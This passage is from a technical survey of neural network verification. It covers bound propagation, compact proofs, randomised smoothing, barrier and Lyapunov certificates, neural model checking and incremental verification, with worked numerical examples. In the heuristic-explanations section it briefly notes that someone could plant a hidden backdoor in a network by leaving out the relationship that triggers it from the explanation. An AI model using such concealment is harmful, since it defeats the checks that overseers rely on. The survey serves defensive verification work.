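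Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, explain where such lengths come from. They consider transformers in which each attention step picks out exactly one position. A small transformer of this kind can check that a text contains a correct binary counter, by comparing each number with the one before it:

```
0000a#0001b#0010a# ... 1111b#
```

The shortest text that passes has 16 numbers. Using 40 binary digits instead of four increases this to over a trillion, although the transformer is still small. The full construction requires texts whose length is doubly exponential in the size of the transformer. Even the shortest violating text can therefore be too long to write down, whereas a violation in a ReLU network always has a short certificate.

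Attention that averages over many positions can count. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) shows that a transformer can accept exactly those texts whose letter counts satisfy a polynomial equation, such as a² = 2b² + 1. Such a transformer accepts at least one text if and only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) points out that no program can decide this for every equation. According to *The Counting Power of Transformers*, the problem arises even in very simple transformers that ignore the order of their input.

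*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that models with ordinary softmax attention can carry out any computation that a computer can, if they write out intermediate steps before they answer. No program can therefore decide in general whether such a model ever finishes.

Deployed models have a maximum text length and a fixed number of bits, so undecidability doesn't apply to them directly. The hardest cases also come from transformers designed to be hard to verify. Sälzer and colleagues add that their results don't rule out incomplete methods, which may stop without an answer.

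### Bound propagation

Bound propagation is an incomplete method that calculates limits on each layer's values from the limits on earlier layers. It needs no case splits, so it can finish on networks far too large for complete search.

The simplest version bounds each neuron separately with an interval, which gives only y ≤ 1 for the example network. Straight lines can give a better limit because they keep x in the formula:

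1. The rule for an undecided ReLU gives h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2.
2. For any slope α between 0 and 1, h2 ≥ αx. If x is positive, h2 = x, which is at least αx. If x is negative, h2 = 0 and αx is at most 0.
3. Subtracting gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = 1/2 + (1/2 − α)x.
4. Because x lies between −1 and 1, y is at most 1/2 + |1/2 − α|.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the limit is 1, which is no better than intervals give. The best choice is α = 1/2, which gives y ≤ 0.5. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by adjusting them in small steps that improve the limit.

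No choice of slope proves y ≤ 0.25, because the relaxation allows x = 0, h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0, which give y = 0.5. In the real network, h1 = 0 when x = 0. One split on h1 rules out these values and proves the property, as in Marabou's proof tree for this network. The fastest complete verifiers combine relaxation with splitting, and split only where the bounds are too loose.

When the bounds are tight enough, they leave a short certificate. Suppose the property were y ≤ 0.6. The certificate would consist of the range of x and the slope 1/2, and a checker could repeat the four steps in exact fractions. This is a Farkas certificate in another form. The constraint h2 ≥ x/2 is half of h2 ≥ x plus half of h2 ≥ 0, so the slope supplies the multipliers. A deeper network needs slopes for each limit that the proof uses, but the certificate has no tree of cases and can't grow exponentially. (The competition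 tools don't have to record these numbers, so a user normally sees only the verdict.)

If the limit comes out too high, the property is not proved, but this is not evidence of a violation. The result y ≤ 0.5 allows a true maximum of 0.5, which would violate y ≤ 0.25, but the actual maximum is 0. An engineer can run the network at the point where the relaxation reaches its maximum, here x = 0, but an output of 0 there doesn't rule out a violation at another input. The remaining options are to split, look for better slopes, or retrain the network for tighter bounds. The α,β-CROWN team trained one of its two competition transformers partly for tight interval bounds.

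### Proofs through a smaller network

Another way to keep a proof manageable is to prove the property for a smaller network that allows every behaviour of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes certificates for this method.

Suppose the example network has a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(0.1x), and the output is y = h1 − h2 + h3. Since h3 lies between 0 and 0.1, an abstract network can leave it out and use y = h1 − h2 + b, where b may be any number between 0 and 0.1. The certificate then needs two proofs:

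- The abstract network satisfies y ≤ 0.25. A split on h1 shows that h1 − h2 ≤ 0, so y ≤ 0.1.
- The abstract network covers the original. It keeps the other weights unchanged, and the range of b contains every value of h3.

Together, the two proofs show that the original network has the property. An existing verifier such as Marabou can produce the first proof by treating b as an extra input with its own bounds. The second needs only interval arithmetic, which a checker can do exactly.

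Leaving out the wrong neuron makes the abstraction useless. If b replaced −h2 instead, it would range from −1 to 0, and the abstract network could output 1.1 at x = 1. The original network outputs 0.1 there, so this is a false counterexample. The procedure would then restore some detail and try again. To save time, it first runs any fast verifier on the abstract network and produces the proofs only if that verifier reports success.

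The tool CORA would merge many neurons with similar bounds at once. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* presents this as work in progress, without an implementation or measurements, so nobody yet knows how much smaller the certificates would be.

Verifiers can also check a large network in pieces. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) describes how to generate a sequence of smaller queries, which need less memory. One proof shows that the outputs of the early layers stay within some set, and the next shows that the later layers behave correctly on every input in that set.

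Whether this works depends on the choice of set. For the original example network, the set "h1 and h2 are between 0 and 1" is too large, because it allows y = 1. The set "h1 ≤ h2" is small enough, but the verifier has to find it and prove that h1 ≤ h2 holds. On 140 properties of seven networks, the method verified nearly seven times as many as the best existing verifiers did.

### Compact proofs of average accuracy

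A proof can be about a model's average performance instead of its performance on the worst input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the 151 models they trained were right on 99.92% of them on average.

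Each proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on a model's true accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. A user checks the claim for one model by running the program, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

| Proof method | Operations (approximate) | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
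| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs depend on knowing how the models work. Gross and colleagues found that the attention layer gives each number n about 3.4 times as much weight as n − 1, then copies the numbers with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

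The second method in the table uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Consider the input 17, 40, 62, 8. If the model is right whenever 62 and the final 8 appear with 17 as the only other number, and also whenever they appear with 40 as the only other number, then it is right when both 17 and 40 are present. The program therefore only needs to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

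Proofs can be made shorter still by treating the attention weight as if it depended only on the size of the number and assuming the worst about everything else. Some terms in these proofs share a variable, and taking the worst case of each term separately lets that variable have two values at once, which is the same mistake that gives y ≤ 1 in the example network. Gross and colleagues reduced the resulting looseness in the bound by moving the average of one term into the other. The last two rows of the table show how much difference this makes.

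The bound also depends on how accurate the explanation is. With the same kind of proof, models whose attention came closer to depending on size alone tended to get higher bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations of how a network works, since a good explanation should make the proof shorter and the bound tighter.

The main obstacle is the part of the weights that nobody can explain. Its effects are small and look like noise, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. For example, 100 errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but they add up to 1 if all the signs match. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the resulting accuracy bound was useless. They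 suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. Their models had only one layer, and the problem may be worse in deeper ones.

A bound on average accuracy also doesn't identify which inputs fail, and a bound of 95.3% allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers. It assumes that all inputs are equally likely, so it is a poor guide to accuracy for a user who mostly sends four numbers that are close together. The method works for other distributions too, but somebody has to specify them, and nobody can do that for the questions people ask a language model.

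### What BlockCert certifies

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) produces certificates for parts of much larger models, including TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. But these certificates record measurements on a fixed set of prompts.

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and some ordinary layers. BlockCert copies a block's weights into a simpler program, runs the program and the original block on a set of prompts, and records in a certificate how far their outputs differ. The certificate also contains hashes, short codes that identify the exact files used. A checker reruns the comparison to confirm that the same files give the same numbers.

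Andric tested TinyLlama on ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. He replaced every block with its copy and compared the two models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. It was about 253.16 for both, with a difference of 0.00006. Since the copies have the same weights, this mainly shows that they do the same arithmetic as the original blocks. It doesn't explain what the weights do, and it isn't a proof about other prompts, as Andric acknowledges.

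The same kind of certificate for the example network could record that y = 0 at x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Anyone could confirm these three values, but the certificate would still be true if the network returned 1 for every x below −0.9.

BlockCert also includes a theorem, checked in Lean, that does cover all inputs. For two blocks, suppose the copies' errors are at most ε₁ and ε₂ on every input, and the second block increases distances by a factor of at most L. Then the total error is at most ε₁ × L + ε₂. With more blocks, the theorem multiplies each error by the factors for all later blocks.

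Measurements can't establish the "on every input" condition, and even if they could, the bound would be far too large to use. Andric's estimated factors for five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If the 21 blocks after the first all had a factor of 160,000, the first block's error of 0.002 would contribute about 4 × 10^106 to the bound. By comparison, the largest error he measured in the whole model was 2.13.

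### Random samples

A random sample can support a claim about untested inputs if it comes from the distribution that the system will face. Suppose an engineer draws 3,000 inputs independently from that distribution and finds no violation of the property. If at least 0.1% of inputs violated it, the chance of this result would be at most 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.1%.

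If n samples contain no violation, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million requires about three million samples. A system with that failure rate could still fail a thousand times in a billion requests.

The calculation gives no protection against people who choose their inputs. If a particular sequence of ten words makes a language model misbehave, a random sample will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knows the sequence can use it every time.

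A stored sample is also weak evidence if the person who made the claim chose it. Suppose the true violation rate is 0.1%. Someone who draws 100 separate samples of 3,000 inputs each has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one with no violations, and could publish only that one. The checker should therefore draw its own sample.

The verifier NNV has an option based on a similar idea, conformal prediction. If an engineer records the outputs for 999 randomly drawn inputs, the output for the next input drawn the same way has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding all of them. Kaulen and colleagues note that this option handles large networks better than NNV's other methods, but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

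### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses samples to obtain a guarantee about every input near a given one. It applies to a modified classifier, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common label. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how far an input can move before this label can change. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy of the input gets the label with probability at least p, where p is more than 1/2, then the label stays the same within the distance

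σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a proportion p of the area under a bell curve lies to the left. The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The result holds because a small change to the image shifts its cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the probability of the label can fall only by a limited amount.

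Suppose σ is 0.25 and all of 1,000 noisy copies of an image get the label 7:

1. If p were below 0.9931, the chance of this result would be less than 0.9931^1000, or about 0.1%. So p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence.
2. Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46.
3. The label therefore stays the same within a distance of 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62.

For a 28 × 28 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker could change one pixel by 0.62 or every pixel by 0.022 without changing the label. The distance grows slowly with more samples, and would reach about 0.80 if 10,000 copies all got the label 7.

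This guarantee needs no assumption about which images people will send, because the engineer chooses the noise. It also works for networks of any size and architecture, since the method only has to run them. But it covers the modified classifier and not the original network, and every certified prediction takes a thousand or more runs. Up to one certificate in a thousand may also be wrong at this confidence level. (In practice, the modified classifier also estimates its most common label from samples, which adds another small chance of error.)

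### Heuristic explanations

Sampling is least useful for very rare failures, and compact proofs work poorly with unexplained noise. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that also funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has been developing heuristic explanations to try to address both problems. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the basic idea, which is to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

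For the example network, suppose that x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Each hidden neuron is then 0 half the time and otherwise evenly spread between 0 and 1. If the neurons were independent, y could exceed 0.25 in two ways:

- h1 is active and h2 inactive, which happens 25% of the time. Then y exceeds 0.25 in 75% of cases, which contributes 18.75%.
- Both are active, which also happens 25% of the time. Then y exceeds 0.25 in about 28% of cases, which contributes about 7%.

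The first estimate of the violation rate is therefore about 26%. However, both neurons compute the same function of x, so they are always equal. Taking this into account changes the estimate to 0, which is correct.

A new argument can overturn a heuristic estimate in this way, but not a valid proof. The advantage of a heuristic explanation is that it doesn't have to assume the worst about everything it leaves out. For 100 small errors with no known pattern, it would predict a total of about 0.1, whereas a proof has to allow for 1. Gross and colleagues suggest that such typical-case guarantees might get around the obstacle they met.

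A heuristic explanation needs a stated input distribution, as a compact proof does. It also assumes that it includes every important relationship between the network's parts. A checker could confirm that an estimate follows from the relationships listed, but not that the list is complete. Someone who trains a network with a hidden backdoor could leave out the relationship that activates it, and the estimated failure rate would be too low.

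## Certificates for systems that run over time

Most of the guarantees so far concern one pass through a network. A controller runs repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. An engineer can cover two steps by joining two copies of the network with the equations of motion in one query. But the query grows with every step, and a proof for 1,000 steps does not cover later ones.

Reachability tools such as CORA calculate a set that contains every state the system could be in at each moment. Daggitt and colleagues note that these guarantees usually hold only up to a fixed time, and that the tools slow down rapidly as the period gets longer.

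Checking that every safe state leads to another safe state can fail even for a system that always stays safe. Suppose a car must stay short of a wall at position 10. At position 9.9, moving toward the wall at 5 per step, the car is safe but will hit the wall at the next step. The check fails because of this state, even if the controller would never let the car get there so fast. The proof needs a smaller set of safe states that excludes this one and that the system never leaves. A single function can describe such a set.

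### Barrier functions

Suppose the state of a system is one number x, and each step changes it to x' = 0.5x. (A network that reads x and subtracts half of it would have this effect.) The system starts with |x| ≤ 0.5, and the safe set is |x| ≤ 1. A barrier function B gives every state a number and satisfies three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
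3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x') ≤ 0.

Together, these conditions prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state. B is at most 0 at the start, and condition 3 keeps it at or below 0 at every later step. By condition 2, no state with B ≤ 0 is unsafe.

The function B(x) = x² − 1 passes all three:

1. If |x| ≤ 0.5, then x² − 1 ≤ −0.75.
2. If |x| > 1, then x² − 1 > 0.
3. If x² ≤ 1, then the next value is 0.25x² − 1, which is at most −0.75.

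A small network can also serve as the certificate. ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1 equals |x| − 1, so a violation of condition 3 would need |x| ≤ 1 and 0.5|x| > 1. If x is positive, these become x ≤ 1 and −0.5x < −1. The Farkas multipliers (0.5, 1) combine them into 0 < −0.5, which is impossible. The negative case works the same way, so two short lists of multipliers are enough to prove a claim about infinitely many steps.

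The barrier function is a certificate for the system, but it needs a certificate of its own, which is a proof that it meets the three conditions. In practice, people often accept a verifier's result instead of a proof, so the verifier remains in the trusted base.

In continuous time there is no next step, so the standard replacement for condition 3 is that B must be falling wherever it equals 0. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition. To see why it is enough, suppose a run starts with B ≤ 0 and later reaches B > 0. B changes continuously, so there is a last moment before then at which B = 0. B is falling at that moment, so it is negative just afterwards and must pass through 0 again to become positive, which contradicts the choice of the last moment.

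### Lyapunov and ranking functions

A barrier function shows that a system avoids something. A Lyapunov function shows that it settles at an equilibrium x*, a state in which it stays once it gets there. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) gives these conditions for a function V on a set S that the system never leaves:

- V(x*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other state in S
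- V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every state in S, with some fixed κ > 0.

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so it approaches 0. If V is continuous and S is closed and bounded, the state must therefore approach x*. For x' = 0.5x, the function V(x) = x² shrinks to a quarter of its previous value at every step, so κ = 0.75.

A convenient choice for S is the set of states where V is at most some constant. The system can't leave this set, because V never rises. But verifiers usually check the conditions only inside a box, so they must also confirm that no step leaves the box.

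A ranking function shows that a system reaches a goal. It assigns each state a non-negative whole number that falls by at least 1 at every step until the system reaches the goal. A system that starts in a state with number n must therefore reach the goal within n steps. If the goal for x' = 0.5x is |x| ≤ 0.1, the number of halvings still needed is a ranking function. Starting from x = 1, its values are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

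The function |x| also falls at every step, but it isn't a ranking function because it can keep falling for ever without reaching 0. A checker that accepted it could "prove" that the system eventually reaches exactly 0, which is false unless the system starts there.

### Training a network to be the function

Engineers have usually designed Lyapunov functions by hand, often starting from the energy of a physical system. For complicated systems, they can train a network to be the function. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes a cycle of training and checking:

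1. Train a small network until it meets the conditions on a sample of states.
2. Ask a verifier for any state that violates a condition.
3. If there is one, add it to the sample and go back to step 1.
4. If the verifier proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.

Suppose the system is x' = 0.5x and the training sample is −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 1.2. The function B(x) = x − 0.75 meets every condition at these four states. The verifier then returns x = −1.2, an unsafe state where B is −1.95. After −1.2 is added to the sample, training might produce B(x) = |x| − 0.75, which meets the conditions everywhere. Nobody has to trust the training, because the verifier rejects bad candidates.

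The search can fail even when a certificate exists. Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran FOSSIL, a tool that uses this loop, ten times on each of 13 systems, with different random starting weights each time. It found a certificate in seven of the ten runs on a system with six state variables, and in eight of the ten on a system with eight state variables. Their own method found certificates for both systems in every run.

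Failures can occur because training gets stuck before it meets all the conditions or because the network is too small to represent any suitable function. The verifier can also run out of time or be unable to decide. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) treats "unknown" as a possible answer from α,β-CROWN in either case. None of these failures shows that the system is unsafe.

A failed check is more informative when the verifier's condition is necessary as well as sufficient. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives such a condition for ReLU networks, so its algorithm can also prove that a candidate is not a barrier function.

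Kranzlmüller and colleagues avoid the loop by training on whole sets of states. At each training step, the method calculates bounds on B over the initial and unsafe sets, and on B's rate of change wherever B could be 0. The training error is 0 only if these bounds prove all three conditions. The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of the 13 systems, which had two to nine state variables, and average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. The networks they compared were tiny, with at most ten neurons in a layer.

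On the system with eight variables, the new method took 1.0 second on average and FOSSIL took 47.7. FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems in the paper's results table, although the paper calls it "consistently slower". On one of those four, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19. Merging training and verification also puts the training code in the trusted base, unless somebody runs a separate verifier on the finished network.

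### Checking larger functions

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verified larger networks in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. A control barrier function only requires that in every state of the set, some permitted control input keeps the system inside. It doesn't assume a particular controller, so whoever builds the controller must make sure it chooses such an input.

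Their method combines bound propagation for the network and its slope with linear bounds on the equations of motion, and splits any region of states where the bounds are too loose. All six networks passed:

| Neurons in hidden layers | Regions examined | Time | Time for dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
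| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

Earlier tools used dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic, for this job. The slowest case had one of the smaller networks but needed over three million regions, so network size isn't the only difficulty. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and even the more demanding examples are simple machines, such as a pole-balancing cart with four variables.

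Neural Lyapunov functions are also hard to verify, even when the networks are small. The method in *Hyperlyve* (2026) took 1,519 seconds to verify one with 80 neurons. α,β-CROWN, which can verify far larger image classifiers, neither proved nor disproved any of the Lyapunov conditions for that network within two hours.

### Neural model checking

Digital circuits also run indefinitely. Their engineers need safety properties, meaning that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, meaning that something good eventually happens. A model checker is a program that decides whether every run of a design has such a property. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) uses neural networks as certificates for liveness.

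Their example is a controller for a buffer that fills from 0 to 7 packets, empties again, and repeats. The buffer must be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. The controller violates this requirement if, after some point, the buffer is never full again or never empty again.

The ranking function that rules out "never full again" is the number of steps until the buffer is next full, plus 1. It is 8 when the buffer is empty and falls to 1 when it is full. If the buffer were never full again, this number would keep falling forever, which is impossible. A similar function rules out "never empty again".

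Giacobbe and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of eight and five neurons on random runs of each circuit. They then rounded the weights to integers and had an SMT solver check every possible step. The circuits also compute with fixed-size integers, so the check has no gap between real and floating-point arithmetic.

The tool solved 180 of 194 tasks within five hours each, compared with 156 for the better of two commercial tools. It failed on all ten tasks for one design, a VGA display controller, because training got stuck, while the commercial tool solved all ten.

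These certificates had to work from every state, including states that the circuit can't reach. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and rises by 1 at each step. Signal a is on while the counter is below 60, and signal b is on when it equals 60. The property is that a stays on until b comes on. A run that started at 61 would violate the property because both signals are off, so no ranking function can work from every state.

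*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adding an inductive invariant, a set that contains every initial state and that no step leaves, like the states with B ≤ 0 for a barrier function. One network supplies both the invariant and the rank. A state belongs to the invariant if the network's output is at most some threshold, and that output is then the state's rank. The rank never rises inside the invariant, so no step can cross the threshold.

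For the counter, the rank can be 61 minus the count while the circuit is waiting for b. The rank falls from 61 to 1 as the count goes from 0 to 60, and the invariant excludes states where the circuit is still waiting with a count above 60.

The new method also replaces gradient descent with an optimisation solver. It starts with no samples and learns only from counterexamples. The table shows how many tasks it and three established model checkers solved, with a limit of five hours per task.

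| Type of property | Tasks | Neural certificates | nuXmv | ABC | rIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 206 | 196 |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 78 | 110 |
| Both | 209 | 172 | 154 | 96 | 129 |

Neural certificates have no advantage for pure safety properties, where older methods already solve almost every task. For properties that combine safety and liveness, the neural certificate method was at least 100 times as fast as the best other tool on 43% of tasks. The extra flexibility of a network matters, since the full method solved 87% of all the tasks and linear functions alone solved 48%.

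The results also vary across designs. The new method solved all ten liveness tasks for the VGA controller but none of the 16 for another design. The 2024 version had solved 15 of those 16. Giacobbe and colleagues describe the designs as textbook level and don't claim that the results carry over to industrial ones.

### Random systems

Suppose each step halves x with probability 2/3 and doubles it with probability 1/3. No barrier function can prove |x| ≤ 1 here, because enough doublings in a row will take any x except 0 out of the safe set. But this is unlikely if x starts small, and a supermartingale certificate can prove how unlikely. It is a function V with three properties:

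- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the average value of V after one step is at most its current value.

For this system V(x) = |x| works, because the average next value is 2/3 × 0.5|x| + 1/3 × 2|x| = |x|. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most V(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state:

1. Imagine that the system freezes as soon as it becomes unsafe. This doesn't change whether it ever becomes unsafe, and the average of V still never rises.
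2. After n steps, the average of V over all possible runs is therefore at most V(x₀).
3. V is at least 1 in the runs that have become unsafe by then, and at least 0 in the others. The average is therefore at least the probability that the system has become unsafe.
4. That probability is at most V(x₀) for every n, so the same limit holds for unlimited time.

If x starts at 0.1, the chance of ever leaving the safe set is at most 10%. The exact chance is 1/16, or 6.25%. To leave, the system must have doubled four more times than it has halved, and the chance of ever increasing that lead by one is 1/2.

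For other systems, no useful bound for unlimited time exists. For example, if the next state is 0.5x plus Gaussian noise, a shock large enough to make the system unsafe will eventually occur with probability 1. A weaker certificate allows the expected value of V to rise by up to c per step. The same argument then shows that the probability of becoming unsafe within n steps is at most V(x₀) + cn.

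Supermartingales can also prove that a system reaches a goal. If V falls by at least ε per step on average until the system reaches the goal, the expected number of steps to get there is at most V(x₀)/ε. Abate lists certificates for several other kinds of property, including reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states.

A verifier can check a network V for the halving and doubling system with a query that contains three copies of V, evaluated at x, 0.5x and 2x. Continuous noise is harder because the average becomes an integral that the verifier has to bound.

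### When the real system differs from the model

Every condition about x' depends on a model of how the system moves. Suppose an engineer proves the barrier conditions for x' = 0.5x, but the real system follows x' = 1.1x. The certificate is valid for the model, so a checker will accept it, but the real system can leave the safe set after eight steps.

A proof can allow for limited differences between the model and the real system. Suppose x' = 0.5x + d, where d is an unknown disturbance between −D and D. The verifier treats d as an extra input and must prove the conditions for every value in that range. If |x| ≤ 1, then |x'| is at most 0.5 + D, so B(x) = x² − 1 remains valid up to D = 0.5. With D = 0.6, no barrier function can prove that the state stays within |x| ≤ 1, because a constant disturbance of 0.6 moves it towards 1.2.

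The same calculation covers errors in the model. If the real next state never differs from 0.5x by more than 0.5 while |x| ≤ 1, the certificate holds for the real system, whatever causes the difference. However, the system is no longer guaranteed to settle at 0, since a constant push of D moves it towards 2D.

The car in a crosswind, which Daggitt and colleagues verified with Vehicle, has two such disturbances: wind changes of up to 1 per step and sensor errors of up to 0.25. Let p be the car's position, v its velocity, w the wind speed, s the sensor reading and f the network. Each step does the following:

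- w' = w + change in wind
- p' = p + v + w'
- s' = p' + sensor error
- v' = v + f(s', s)

Let q = p + v + w, which is where the car would go next if the wind stayed the same. If |p| < 3 and |q| < 2 hold at one step, they hold at the next:

1. The new position is q plus the change in wind, so |p'| < 2 + 1 = 3.
2. Both sensor readings are therefore between −3.25 and 3.25. On that range, the solver has proved that f(s', s) + 2s' − s lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25.
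3. Since v + w' = p' − p, the new q is f(s', s) + 2p' − p. Replacing the positions with sensor readings changes this by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, so |q'| < 1.25 + 0.75 = 2.

The car therefore never gets 3 or more units from the centre of the road. The argument leaves no margin for larger changes in the wind. If the wind could change by 1.5 per step, p' could be almost 3.5 and the sensor could read almost 3.75, which is outside the range where the solver has proved anything about the network.

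Somebody has to justify the bounds on the disturbances. Abate distinguishes uncertainty that more data could reduce, such as an imprecisely known parameter, from outside disturbances that no amount of observation removes. Measurements can narrow the range for a car's mass, but the strongest gust on record doesn't limit the next one. (For a general AI system, even writing down a model of its surroundings is an unsolved problem.)

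*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) derives a model of an unknown system from a single recorded run, which has to be varied enough to determine the equations. It then relaxes condition 3 with k-induction, a proof method that uses several consecutive steps instead of one. This produced certificates in cases where the ordinary conditions failed, although the training loop still scales poorly. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the form of the equations, because a finite recording can't determine an arbitrary function. If the system changes after the recording, for example because a part wears out, the certificate no longer applies.

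## Properties that change or cannot be fully written down

A certificate covers one network and one property. If engineers retrain the network or revise the property, the old certificate may no longer apply, though they can often reuse parts of its proof. A requirement such as "the assistant must not cause harm" raises a different problem because it has no formula that everyone accepts.

### Revising the property

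A learned clause rules out a combination of phases that no solution to the query can have. If a new query allows only some of the inputs and outputs that the old one allowed, it has no new solutions, so the clause is still true. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, call such a query a refinement of the old one. They prove that clauses remain valid under refinement and reuse them in later runs of a verifier.

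A clause may no longer hold for a wider query. Suppose the input x of the example network lies between 0.1 and 1. The verifier can derive the clause that h1 is not inactive, because h1 is inactive only when x ≤ 0. If the engineer then widens the range to −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the clause no longer holds, since x = −0.5 makes h1 inactive. A verifier that kept the clause would skip all negative inputs and could miss a violation there.

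The effect of changing an output condition is easy to get wrong because the query contains the negated property. Relaxing the property from y ≤ 0.25 to y ≤ 0.5 narrows the query from y > 0.25 to y > 0.5, so every clause remains valid. Tightening the property to y ≤ 0.1 widens the query to y > 0.1, and clauses may no longer be valid.

The Farkas vectors show which parts of a proof remain valid for a wider query. Marabou's proof for the example network has two leaves, with the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1). After the checker multiplies them out, neither uses a bound on x, so the proof is valid for any range of x. The clause "h1 is active" also holds in that query for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, but for a different reason. An inactive h1 would make y at most 0, which contradicts the output condition.

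A checker can therefore multiply out the old vectors with the new bounds before the verifier starts a new search. If the engineer tightens the property to y ≤ 0.1, the largest value at each leaf rises from −0.25 to −0.1, which is still negative, so the old proof also proves the stronger property. If a leaf fails this test, the verifier only has to search that leaf again.

Elsaleh and colleagues added clause reuse to Marabou. At each step of the search, the SAT solver CaDiCaL checks the neuron phases fixed so far against the inherited clauses. It can then end the branch or force the phases of other neurons.

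One test looked for the largest distance ε at which a digit classifier is robust. The verifier tries one value of ε after another and narrows the interval each time. Suppose it finds a violation at 0.08, proves robustness at 0.04 and then tries 0.06. It can reuse clauses from 0.08, even though that query ended in a counterexample, but not clauses from 0.04, because the input region there was smaller. Reuse cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. With reuse, the verifier finished 185 of 1,000 images within the time limit, compared with 160 without it.

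The largest gain came from queries about a Lyapunov function for a docking spacecraft. When a query timed out, the verifier split its input region in half and reused the clauses in both halves. The average time for 491 queries fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speedup. In a third test, the verifier searched for a small set of image features that fixes a traffic-sign classifier's answer whatever the other features are. Reuse barely changed the size of the final set, which averaged 844 features instead of 849. That test included only the 70 of 1,000 images that produced clauses to reuse.

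These savings are in solving time. A certificate for the new query must also justify each inherited clause, but it can copy the old justification, because a Farkas vector that gives a contradiction still gives one when the bounds tighten.

A verifier can sometimes reuse part of an earlier proof even when neither query's input range contains the other's. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* describes speed-ups from sharing proof work between properties of one unchanged network. For example, suppose a verifier has settled a query about 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.2 by proving that y ≤ 0.25 whenever the hidden values h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 0.2. A new query about −1 ≤ x ≤ 0.1 includes inputs outside the first range, but its hidden values lie between 0 and 0.1, so the earlier proof about hidden values settles it too.

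### Retraining the network

Changing the weights changes the equations, so a checker has to test every Farkas vector again. The old tree of splits still covers all cases, though, because every neuron is still either active or inactive.

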